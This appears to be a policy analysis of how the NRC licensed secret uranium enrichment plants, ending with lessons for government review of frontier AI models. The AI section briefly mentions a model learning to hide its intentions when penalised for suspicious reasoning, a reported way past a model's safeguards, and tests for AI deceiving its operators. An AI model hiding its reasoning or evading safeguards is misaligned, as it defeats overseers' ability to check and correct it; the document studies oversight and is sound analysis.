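In May, the NRC had already created a separate Board for the uncontested hearing, with the same three judges who handled the petitions, Emily Krause, David Smith and Arielle Miller. On 13 July, four days after rejecting the petitions, they asked the commissioners to name a classification adviser. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Request to Commission* (2026), they wrote that they wanted help addressing the laser process "as openly and transparently as practicable" without disclosing anything classified. They evidently planned to examine the process and publish as much of the discussion as they could.

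On 3 August the Council appealed against the rejection of its petition. Four days later the commissioners set out a new approach in their order for Project IKE. If there is a contested hearing, they do not intend to hold an uncontested one as well. If there is no contested hearing, they will announce procedures for an uncontested one later.

On 26 August the commissioners applied the new approach to Paducah. The NRC's *CLI-26-12 Order* (2026) ended the uncontested hearing and reopened the contested case, which the Board had closed after rejecting both petitions. It declared that the contested case was the hearing the law required. The commissioners noted that the reopening did not affect the Council's pending appeal.

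The NRC published its final environmental report two months later, in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory milestone for US laser enrichment plant* (2026). It issued the licence on 30 November. The commissioners' procedures for Paducah barred the staff from approving an application while the hearing was pending, so the Council's appeal had presumably failed by then.

Apparently no judge examined the classified record. In the contested case, the judges decided only whether to admit two petitioners, whose objections did not concern that record. For the uncontested hearing, the staff would have submitted their testimony, with the full application attached, within a week of finishing both the safety and environmental reports, but the commissioners cancelled the hearing before the environmental report was complete. The commissioners may have read classified material before the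 licence was issued, but they head the agency whose review the judges would have checked.

### The Commission's reasons, and the case against them

The commissioners gave little explanation. The August order states that they had considered the procedures for both plants and decided, on their own initiative, to use the Project IKE procedures for Paducah. The transcript of the vote, the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026), describes the purpose as aligning the two cases. All five commissioners voted in favour and none commented. The session was scheduled for 8:30 a.m., and the order was electronically signed at 8:37. The session could be this short because the commissioners had already settled their votes. Martin's memo on the decision lists further comments by the commissioners in an enclosure that is not public.

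NRC regulations prescribe formal procedures for a new enrichment plant's hearing, which let parties question witnesses before the hearing and cross-examine them during it. In the Project IKE order, the commissioners also replaced these with simplified procedures, in which judges normally ask the questions. The order gives efficiency and streamlining as reasons and cites a 2004 ruling in which a federal appeals court upheld such procedures. But it doesn't explain why a contested hearing should make an uncontested one unnecessary.

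There is a reasonable case for the change. Section 193 requires a hearing on the record but doesn't specify that judges must check matters nobody disputes. Opponents at Paducah had 60 days to come forward, and a Board answered those who did in writing. The staff still had to complete their review, which an uncontested hearing would not have repeated. The four earlier uncontested hearings on enrichment plants had all ended in licences.

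The claim that the Paducah proceeding amounted to a hearing is weak. When the commissioners reopened it, the Board had heard arguments about who could take part and which objections were admissible, but no evidence about whether the plant was safe. The 2004 court ruling was about how much access to documents and witnesses the parties to a hearing should have, so it doesn't settle whether a case with no admitted opponent can count as a hearing.

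In March the commissioners had told states, local governments and tribes that they could send statements to the uncontested hearing even if they took no part in a contested one. The change came in August, more than three months after the deadline for joining the contested case. Any county that had planned to wait for the staff's findings and then put its questions to the judges lost the chance.

The time saved was modest. The Board would have had to rule within three months of receiving the staff's testimony, which was due a week after the last staff report. Some of the judges' work could have overlapped with the staff's, as their early request for an adviser suggests.

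But the judges lost their chance to question the staff about a new technology. TMIA's *Update on Paducah Enrichment*, by a Pennsylvania group that campaigns on nuclear safety, stresses that laser enrichment has never operated at commercial scale. The March order told the staff to focus their testimony on features like this. Outside engineers could make up for a missing hearing on an ordinary chemical plant by studying its published design, but at Paducah they can't see the part that is new.

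At Paducah, the commissioners treated two failed petitions as enough to make the proceeding a contested hearing. If they read the Project IKE order the same way, a failed petition will leave the centrifuge plant with no judge checking the staff's review. The commissioners have promised an uncontested hearing if nobody petitions, so an objector with a weak case would then do more for public scrutiny by not petitioning.

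## Has the arrangement worked?

The NRC has granted a licence in every enrichment case it took to a final decision, and secrecy seems to have delayed those decisions only a little. It is much harder to tell whether the designs have stayed secret, because the NRC withholds most of what it knows about security lapses. The agency has also refused to make applicants assess whether a new plant would help other countries build bombs.

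### How long the decisions took

Times in the table start from the day the company filed the safety part of its application. The dates come mainly from licensing histories such as the NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services Gas Centrifuge Facility* and the WISE Uranium Project's *Centrus Portsmouth "American Centrifuge Plant" project, USA*. The Lead Cascade was a test installation of up to 240 centrifuges that USEC ran at Piketon before it tried to build its commercial plant.

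| Project | Filed | Staff finished both reports | Outcome | Months of staff review | Months from reports to licence | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiborne | January 1991 | – | Withdrawn in 1998 | – | – | About 7 years, no licence |
| Lead Cascade (test) | 12 February 2003 | Early 2004 | Licensed 24 February 2004 | About 12 | Under 1 | 12 |
| National Enrichment Facility | 12 December 2003 | 15 June 2005 | Licensed 23 June 2006 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
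| American Centrifuge Plant | 23 August 2004 | 11 September 2006 | Licensed 13 April 2007 | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| Eagle Rock | 30 December 2008 | February 2011 | Licensed 12 October 2011 | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| GLE Wilmington | 26 June 2009 | 29 February 2012 | Licensed 25 September 2012 | 32 | 7 | 39 |
| GLE Paducah | 27 June 2025 | About October 2026 | Licensed 30 November 2026 | About 16 | About 1 | 17 |

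The NRC counts 16 months for its Paducah review, starting on 4 August 2025, when it accepted the application. According to World Nuclear News, the NRC describes this as twice as fast as its past reviews of commercial enrichment plants. That is about right when measured from filing, since the four earlier commercial licences took 33.5 months on average and Paducah took 17.

Faster staff work accounts for about nine of the 16.5 months saved. The other seven or eight were saved after the staff had finished. In the earlier cases, judges still had to complete hearings and write decisions at that point. At Paducah, the commissioners had already cancelled the uncontested hearing, which would have added about three months at most.

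The next decision may be faster still, since the NRC's target for Project IKE is June 2027, 15 months after Orano filed. Orano has promised the staff a detailed comparison of the Project IKE and Eagle Rock applications to help them reuse their Eagle Rock review, according to World Nuclear News' *US enrichment plant begins accelerated review*.

### Did secrecy cause the delays?

The NRC's schedules give dates without reasons, so the only way to tell is to compare the cases.

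The Lead Cascade used full-size classified centrifuges, and NRC staff reviewed it in a year, so reviewing a classified centrifuge design evidently doesn't take two years. The Lead Cascade was an easier case in other ways, since it had "really no net enrichment", as the staff told the commissioners in 2009, and needed only a short environmental assessment.

Opposition doesn't explain much of the delay either. The National Enrichment Facility was the only plant licensed after a contested hearing, and it was the fastest of the four early commercial cases. Its hearings took about five months longer than the uncontested ones elsewhere, and none of the objections depended on the classified design. Claiborne took far longer and never got a licence, but the main disputes there were about the company's finances and the effects on two neighbouring Black communities.

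While the judges were considering the New Mexico case, the staff added three supplements to their safety report, on the computer codes for preventing accidental chain reactions, the Energy Department's price for taking depleted uranium, and Urenco's purchase of Westinghouse's share in the company. Only the last involved secrecy, because the staff had to check foreign ownership again. They finished that supplement on 16 May 2006, two weeks before the judges ruled on the contested issues, so it probably didn't cause a delay.

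The review of the Wilmington laser plant is the one most likely to have been delayed by secrecy. Nobody asked for a hearing, according to an NRC press release, yet the staff took 32 months, about nine more than their average for the three centrifuge plants. Secrecy could explain some of the difference, but so could the staff's unfamiliarity with the technology. The Paducah review suggests that unfamiliarity mattered more, because the staff reviewed the same process there in half the time even though it was still secret.

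At Paducah, NRC staff also worked on safety without waiting for the full security plans. In their letter accepting the application, they scheduled a draft safety report for December 2025, three months before GLE had to describe those plans in full. They warned that missing the March 2026 deadline could affect the review.

The staff did the environmental and safety reviews at the same time. The environmental review delayed their work only at Eagle Rock, where they finished the safety review in September 2010 and the environmental statement five months later. At the American Centrifuge Plant, the environmental statement came out four months before the safety report.

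The table leaves out two burdens of secrecy. The first is preparation before filing. Louisiana Energy Services began talking to the NRC in March 2002, 21 months before it filed, and some of the work on clearances and classification may take place in such a period. The second is a delay for the public. The judges authorised the American Centrifuge licence on 13 April 2007, but the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Issuance of Redacted Initial Decision)* (2007) shows that outsiders could not read the decision until 24 April, because officials first had to check it for export-controlled, proprietary and other privileged information. The check did not delay the company, which had its licence on 13 April.

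### Licensed but never built

Money problems have delayed American enrichment plants much more than the NRC has. Before Paducah, the agency had licensed four commercial plants with a combined capacity of about 22 million SWU a year, nearly twice what US reactor operators bought in 2025. Companies have built about a fifth of that capacity.

| Plant | Licensed capacity (million SWU a year) | Running now |
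|---|---|---|
| National Enrichment Facility (Urenco USA) | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| American Centrifuge Plant | 3.8 | About 0.005 |
| Eagle Rock | 6.6 | Nothing |
| GLE Wilmington | Up to 6 | Nothing |

The figure for the American Centrifuge Plant is an estimate that assumes each of its 16 machines performs like the 11,500 in the licensed design. USEC started construction in May 2007, a month after getting its licence. By then its cost estimate had risen from at most $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion, and in 2008 it reached $3.5 billion. In July 2009 the Energy Department refused the company a $2 billion loan guarantee, and work stopped. USEC went bankrupt in 2014 and emerged as Centrus, which announced in December 2025 that it had begun making centrifuges for a commercial plant.

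According to the WISE Uranium Project, officials refused the guarantee because they didn't think the technology was commercially proven. The NRC had licensed the same machines two years earlier, but it judges whether a plant would be safe and secure, so a company can get a licence for a plant that would lose money.

Eagle Rock and Wilmington failed mainly because demand for enrichment fell. Some countries shut down reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which left the industry with too much enrichment capacity. Wilmington's owners slowed the project in 2014, citing market conditions. Cameco wrote off its entire investment of 184 million Canadian dollars that year, and in 2017 Hitachi expected a loss of about $620 million from its withdrawal, according to the WISE Uranium Project.

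GLE may also run short of time at Paducah. As of 2022, the Energy Department's agreement to sell GLE depleted uranium required the plant to be operating by the end of 2030, about 49 months after the licence. Urenco took 48 months to go from licence to first production in New Mexico, installing centrifuges that already worked in Europe.

### Keeping the secrets

The NRC's rules are meant to prevent another theft like A. Q. Khan's. No such theft from an NRC-licensed enrichment plant seems to have become public, which is mildly reassuring. But a company might not notice for years that someone had copied a drawing, because the original would still be in the safe. The record is also short, because only one full-scale plant has operated under these rules, and only since 2010.

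The NRC inspects every enrichment company and its contractors each year for compliance with the rules on clearances and classified matter, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). At least three sets of violations have become public in some form.

The first concerned the laser test loop at Wilmington. In 2011 the NRC fined GE-Hitachi $45,000 for five violations involving a contractor's employee. The public learned some of this because the Associated Press obtained the violation letter under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC cited "a significant lack of management attention" and found that some violations were wilful, but that "no actual consequences resulted". It blacked out its description of the violations.

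An outsider therefore can't tell whether someone left a safe unlocked or carried a drawing home. "No actual consequences" could mean that investigators accounted for every document, or only that they found no sign of a leak, which would be much weaker evidence.

The fine was less than a hundredth of one percent of GLE's value. Cameco paid $123.8 million for 24% of the company in 2008, which valued all of it at about $516 million. The NRC's more serious threat is that it can withdraw a site's clearance, which would stop the work.

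The second set of violations was at Centrus's headquarters in Bethesda. In May 2016, inspectors found that the company had failed to mark classified drafts properly and had processed classified information on a computer system the government had not approved. The NRC rated both violations Severity Level IV, the lowest of its four levels. A marking error is mostly clerical, but an unapproved computer could expose a lot of information if it were connected to the internet. The low rating suggests that the NRC thought little or nothing had leaked.

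The public knows almost nothing about the third. In March 2023 the NRC issued a special inspection report on the American Centrifuge Plant that identified "apparent violations". The NRC did not disclose what they were, and they may not have involved classified matter.

The NRC is much more open about safety. On 18 February 2023, transport equipment at the Piketon site hit a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, cracking a weld and causing a small release. The public notice gives the time of the emergency declaration to the minute, the damaged part, and the instruction for staff to take shelter. Six weeks later, the NRC told the public only that a company at the same site had apparently broken NRC rules.

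It is unclear whether the NRC's inspector general, who audits the agency independently, has ever examined how enrichment companies protect classified matter. Such an audit would help because outsiders can't judge the companies' lapses or how well inspectors find them. If a company has no published violations, it may have committed none, inspectors may have missed them, or the NRC may not have published its letters about them.

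The NRC has good reason to withhold some details, since a description of an unrepaired weakness would help a thief. But companies already send it monthly logs of their lesser lapses, and it could publish industry-wide yearly totals by type and severity without revealing where any weakness was. Readers could then at least see whether the record was getting better or worse.

### The petition on proliferation

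In November 2010 Francis Slakey, the physicist who had warned in *Nature* about undetectable laser plants, petitioned the NRC on behalf of the American Physical Society (APS). He asked the agency to change its rules to require anyone applying to build an enrichment plant, or a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, to assess how the project might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

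Slakey argued that applications already contained relevant information, but that it was scattered and nobody put it together. He gave examples of questions that could go unanswered:

- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
- Could someone build and run such a plant without being detected?
- Does the technology need unusual parts whose purchase would give away a secret plant?

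He also pointed out that GLE had done its own assessment for Wilmington without revealing secrets, delaying the project or adding much to its cost. The NRC replied that GLE had done the assessment for its own purposes and that the staff had not considered it in their review.

The NRC heard from 2,389 commenters, nearly all of them in favour, though most had sent identical emails. It counted two letters against, one from an industry representative and one from an individual.

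The staff licensed the Wilmington plant while they were still considering the petition it had prompted. A Dr Thomasson had written to the agency on 29 August 2012 to ask for a proliferation assessment before the licensing decision, but the NRC replied after it had issued the licence. A month after issuing the licence, the staff recommended refusing the petition. The commissioners agreed in May 2013, two and a half years after Slakey had filed it.

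The NRC mainly argued that a private company's assessment would be of little use because the company has no access to intelligence about who is trying to get enrichment technology. That is a good answer to the question of which countries might want a laser plant, but a poor one to Slakey's own examples, which are largely about engineering. GLE knows better than any intelligence agency how easily someone could reconfigure its equipment and which parts are hard to buy. One commenter assumed that the NRC would check the company's answers against classified information.

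The NRC concluded that the government had already considered SILEX's proliferation risks before GLE applied for a licence. It based this on a 1999 assessment by the State Department, which leads the government's work on proliferation, for the agreement that allowed SILEX to come from Australia to the United States. But that assessment was ten years old when GLE applied, and GLE had not yet tested the process in its Wilmington test loop. The assessment also concerned the agreement with Australia, and the NRC acknowledged in the same notice that such assessments do not address its domestic licensing decisions.

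The NRC argued that existing rules cover the risks. It pointed to its requirements for measuring and accounting for uranium to address diversion, and to international export-control lists to address unusual parts. It also said it knew of no technology that would be too small to detect. The main building at Wilmington would cover about 600,000 square feet on a site of nearly 100 acres, and the NRC expected the plant to give off distinctive environmental traces.

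The size of a commercial plant is weak evidence about the size of a secret one. A secret plant making 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, would need a capacity of about 4,800 SWU a year, less than a thousandth of Wilmington's maximum. If the floor space shrank in proportion, the plant would take up about 500 square feet, the size of a large garage. A real one would need more room for pumps, power and uranium handling, but it would still be far smaller than Wilmington.

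The NRC's comparison with centrifuges is more convincing. The agency expected the laser plant to be a third to a half smaller than a centrifuge plant and to use about as much energy. If those proportions also hold for small plants, lasers would make a secret plant somewhat easier to hide, but most of the difficulty of detecting one would already exist because of centrifuges.

Rochelle Bavol's *Staff Requirements* (2013), the memo that records the commissioners' vote, notes that the NRC's rules and guidance hardly used the word "proliferation" and never defined it. Despite the refusal, the commissioners told the staff to define the word, explain publicly how the agency deals with the problem, and review the rules periodically for technologies the agency had not licensed before. They also thought that companies might do well to consider Slakey's questions at the design stage, but that the NRC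 didn't need to review the answers.

Slakey called the refusal "unfortunate" in the American Physical Society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013). The society urged companies to commission independent assessments voluntarily. Companies can decline to do so, and those that commission an assessment can keep the result private, as GLE could.

### What "not inimical" means

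The NRC may not license a plant that would be "inimical to the common defense and security". The Atomic Energy Act defines "common defense and security" only as the common defense and security of the United States, so the agency has a lot of room to interpret it.

The NRC's refusal of the petition shows how it uses that room. It looks mainly at controls in and around the plant:

- guards and barriers that protect the uranium
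- accounting that would reveal missing uranium or unauthorised enrichment
- clearances and the protection of classified information
- controls on exports

The NRC also consults other agencies about threats and considers foreign involvement in the company. It does not consider whether a licence would show the world that a new technology works, whether other countries would follow the American example, or whether a technology it turned down would be developed abroad. The last of these would usually favour granting a licence, so the NRC's narrow reading doesn't always help the applicant.

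There is a good case for this division of labour. Whether the United States should develop laser enrichment at all is a question for elected officials, and five commissioners with expertise in nuclear safety have no special claim to answer it. Its weakness is that nobody else has to answer the question before the NRC issues a licence. The NRC told the petitioners that a licensing case was the wrong forum, but it could not name another step at which the government must weigh the effects of building a particular plant.

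One commenter accused the NRC of a double standard because its environmental statements counted national security benefits in a plant's favour but treated national security risks as outside their scope. The NRC replied that the petition wasn't about environmental law. The asymmetry remains. When the NRC licensed Paducah, its chairman, Ho Nieh, called strengthening the American fuel cycle essential to national security. That was a press statement, not a legal finding, but the NRC has no equivalent occasion to discuss the risks.

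Some of the reassurances from 2013 are also out of date. That year the NRC noted that every enrichment applicant had limited its product to 10% uranium-235 or less. Centrus has since enriched uranium to 19.75% under an NRC licence, and General Matter has applied to enrich above 10%. BWX Technologies, which makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors, plans to apply in early 2027 to license a centrifuge plant in Tennessee that would eventually produce highly enriched uranium for the government.

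The State Department had to assess SILEX only because the technology came from abroad. For an American invention, the NRC said, the inventor instead reports the discovery to the Energy Department, which decides what to classify. LIS Technologies, an American company that describes its process as American in origin, plans to apply in spring 2027 for a license for a laser enrichment plant at Oak Ridge with a capacity of 5.5 million SWU a year. Classification would protect the details of that process, but it would not require anyone to decide whether building the plant was wise.

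## What is secret in a review of a frontier AI model, and who can classify it?

A centrifuge drawing is already secret by law when a reviewer receives it. Very little of what an AI developer would want to keep from the public has that status, because most of it is private information outside the nuclear field, which the government generally has no power to classify.

### What a developer would hold back

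Suppose a developer had to give reviewers a safety case for a new model, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Some of the evidence would be dangerous or costly to publish.

| Material | Harm from publishing it | Can the US government classify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers on nuclear weapons design | Helps a bomb-maker | Yes, whoever wrote them |
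| The developer's own biological and chemical findings | Shows which steps a model can help with | Generally not |
| The developer's own cyber findings | Reveals software flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Generally not |
| Results of the government's own tests | Reveals the same things, and what the government looks for | Yes, if disclosure could damage national security |
| Model weights | Lets anyone with enough computers run the model | Generally not |
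| How the developer guards the weights | Helps a thief | Generally not |
| Training methods | Helps competitors | Generally not |

The weights are the numbers that make up a model. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Someone who steals a centrifuge drawing still has years of engineering ahead, but stolen weights work as soon as the thief has enough computers. The thief can also strip out the safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, and a review after release comes too late to protect them.

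Cyber findings lose most of their danger once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the fix, but a finding that a model can coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus does not become less dangerous in this way.

Reviewers may need to know the training methods to interpret other evidence. For example, if a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning looked suspicious, the model may have learned to hide its intentions, so reasoning that looks harmless would prove little. Competitors would also like to know these methods. Trade secret law lets the company sue anyone who steals them, and a federal statute makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Neither law stops the company from publishing its own methods.

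Test questions also need protection for a reason unrelated to weapons. A developer that has the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the score meaningless.

### Testing a model on nuclear secrets

Testing AI models for nuclear risks is the one area of review where the government, rather than the developer, has most of the secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for these risks on a Top Secret computer system in April 2024.

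The tests could not have been run in an ordinary office. Even a question about one property of one material can reveal that bomb designers care about that property. A correct answer from the model may be Restricted Data, in which case the computer that produced it holds classified information. The testers therefore have to put the model, the company's most valuable secret, on a classified government computer.

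Anthropic and the NNSA later found a way, outside that system, for the company to benefit from the government's classified knowledge without receiving it. The NNSA supplied a list of indicators that separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, and Anthropic used it to train a classifier, a program that sorts conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the harmful requests in a set of artificial prompts and had flagged no harmless ones. The test was small, and a determined person would phrase requests differently.

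It is unclear whether the work has continued. Relations between Anthropic and the government worsened in early 2026, when the administration designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Gizmodo, it did so because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

A developer can also come across nuclear secrets on its own. If an employee without a clearance gets a model to explain correctly how part of a warhead works, the transcript probably contains Restricted Data, because the definition doesn't require a human author. The employee may have no way of knowing this, because under Energy Department policy cleared staff are supposed to neither confirm nor deny such information.

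Nobody seems to have ruled publicly on whether the weights of a model that can produce Restricted Data are themselves Restricted Data. If they were, the developer could not keep them on its ordinary servers or sell access to the model, which gives the Energy Department a reason not to raise the question.

### Why officials cannot classify a company's findings

The subjects listed in the 2009 executive order on classification are broad enough to cover most worrying AI results, since they include weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters related to national security. The obstacle is that the order also requires the government to own, produce or control the information.

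If a developer pays its own virologists to test whether a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, and they find that it does, no official can classify their report. The order covers the subject, but the government had no part in the work. If a government laboratory then runs the same test on the same model, officials can classify the laboratory's report. The company can still publish its own, provided it has not signed an agreement to keep it secret and has not drawn on classified information.

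The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. No agency originates a company's private research, so an official would find it hard to argue that the government "controls" a finding because it has a copy or because export rules apply.

The order also covers information produced *for* the government, so if an agency hires a developer to run a test, officials can classify the result. A company that wants government help with a dangerous finding can therefore bring the work under the classification system through a contract, but it can also decline.

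### What a statute would have to change

Congress could create a new category of secret for AI, modeled on Restricted Data, that would cover certain findings from the moment someone made them. Congress would have to define those findings narrowly, because much of a model's information about viruses comes from journals that anyone can read, whereas most of what the United States knew about atomic bombs in 1946 came from a secret government project. A broad definition would apply to university biologists as well as AI companies. It would also invite a constitutional challenge, and no court has yet decided such a challenge for nuclear information.

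A narrower law could let a senior official classify a particular private finding after examining it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a partial precedent. It lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if the inventor is a private citizen who took no public money. An order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. But the Act covers only patent applications, so it doesn't reach training methods that a developer keeps as trade secrets.

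Either kind of law would have to specify who could keep working with the information. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who generally can't get US clearances, so some of the people who made a discovery might lose access to it. They might also be the people best placed to fix the problem.

Congress could instead leave classification rules unchanged and require companies to give the government certain findings, with legal protection for the findings once the government has them. This would let the government learn of a danger without giving it the power to silence the company.

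### Who tests models now

In late 2026 the main government testers in both countries work by agreement with the companies.

| Body | Basis for its tests | Secrecy | Power to refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's AI centre (CAISSI) | Agreements with developers | Some tests in classified settings; no longer publishes its reports | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Executive order of June 2026; developers take part voluntarily | Classified cyber benchmark | None |
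| NNSA | Cooperation with Anthropic | Classified nuclear tests | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | Publishes some results | None |

CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 NIST announced an expanded set of agreements that let the centre evaluate models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do. Staff from several agencies take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

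Gizmodo reported in June that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had directed the centre to stop publishing its reports. In November it still wasn't publishing them and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that politics would affect the centre's findings, while others thought the link might bring it more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

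The centre still helps others publish. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI had released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A published test shows outsiders what the government considers worth measuring, but not how a particular model did in the centre's own evaluations.

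The NSA's role comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

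The government can classify this benchmark because it produces it. The White House has also withheld the voluntary framework built around it. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It still had not published the document on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

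There is a good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, but a much weaker one for the rules on who submits what and when. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also warns that developers might decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short, and that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

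The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't rely on money from AI companies. But they depend for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

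The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. The government set it up in 2023 as a research body and stated that it was not a regulator. The institute tests models before and after release and publishes some of its findings. British classification covers information that the government creates or receives. It can therefore protect the institute's copy of a company's findings, but it doesn't stop the company from publishing them.

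### Can anyone refuse a release?

No US or British body has a general power to refuse a release because a model failed a safety test. The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took two models off the market by other means.

On 12 June the department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, and within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

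The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts, and an outsider could not tell who was right. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

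The legal basis is doubtful in several ways, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

- Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify the item.
- The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.
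- The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from everywhere.

The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

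Export control is a poor substitute for a safety decision because it regulates which foreigners may receive a technology. It would be hard to apply to a model that mainly helped American criminals. Informal government pressure may matter as much as export control. On the same day in June, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though no law required this.

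Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism.

### The bills in Congress

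Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the best-known AI testing bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a programme at the Energy Department to run classified tests for dangers such as loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and AI systems that deceive their operators. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department could propose another definition of these systems, but only Congress could put it into effect.

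Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The ban on release depends only on taking part, so a developer could release a model that did badly in every test, as long as it had supplied what the department asked for. The bill leaves licensing to a later plan, which the department would have to send Congress within 360 days and update every year.

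The Energy Department is a sensible place to run the nuclear tests, since it already has the secrets and the cleared staff. It could classify the results of its own tests under the existing order, so the bill doesn't need to change classification law for that. But the bill doesn't set rules for how the department must protect the weights and training data it collects, or settle whether a developer may publish the report it receives. The June executive order is voluntary, but it does make access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk.

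The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse.

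Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this testing "informally" and wanted a firmer process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of a rival House bill, wanted AI safety overseen publicly by the Commerce Department "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Her bill would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and override state laws on AI development for three years.

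Two other proposals would give officials the power that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill leaves out. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Stan reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

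## Which parts of the NRC's practice would carry over to AI?

Most of the NRC's methods for handling secrets could work in a review of AI models, with changes. Its method for judging safety would transfer less well, because it relies on hazards that engineers have understood for decades and on designs that hardly change during a review.

Many scholars have drawn lessons for AI from nuclear history, but none seem to have looked at enrichment licensing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 such works. Most concern the early atomic age, rivalry between states or international bodies. The few on domestic regulation look at nuclear power and at other risky industries such as aviation and medicines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compared training an AI model with enriching uranium, likening chips to centrifuges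 and data centres to enrichment plants, but it focused on how governments could monitor both. The comparison of licensing methods here is therefore new, and specialists have not yet had a chance to check it.

### Secure rooms and cleared reviewers

The AI counterpart of a facility clearance is government approval of a room and a computer system at the developer's offices, where reviewers can test an unreleased model and read the records. NRC staff likewise read parts of USEC's full safety analysis on the company's premises at Piketon. Reviewers who work on site don't need their own copy of the model's weights, so the government doesn't build up a collection of weights that thieves would want. Only the tests involving nuclear weapons secrets would have to run on a government system.

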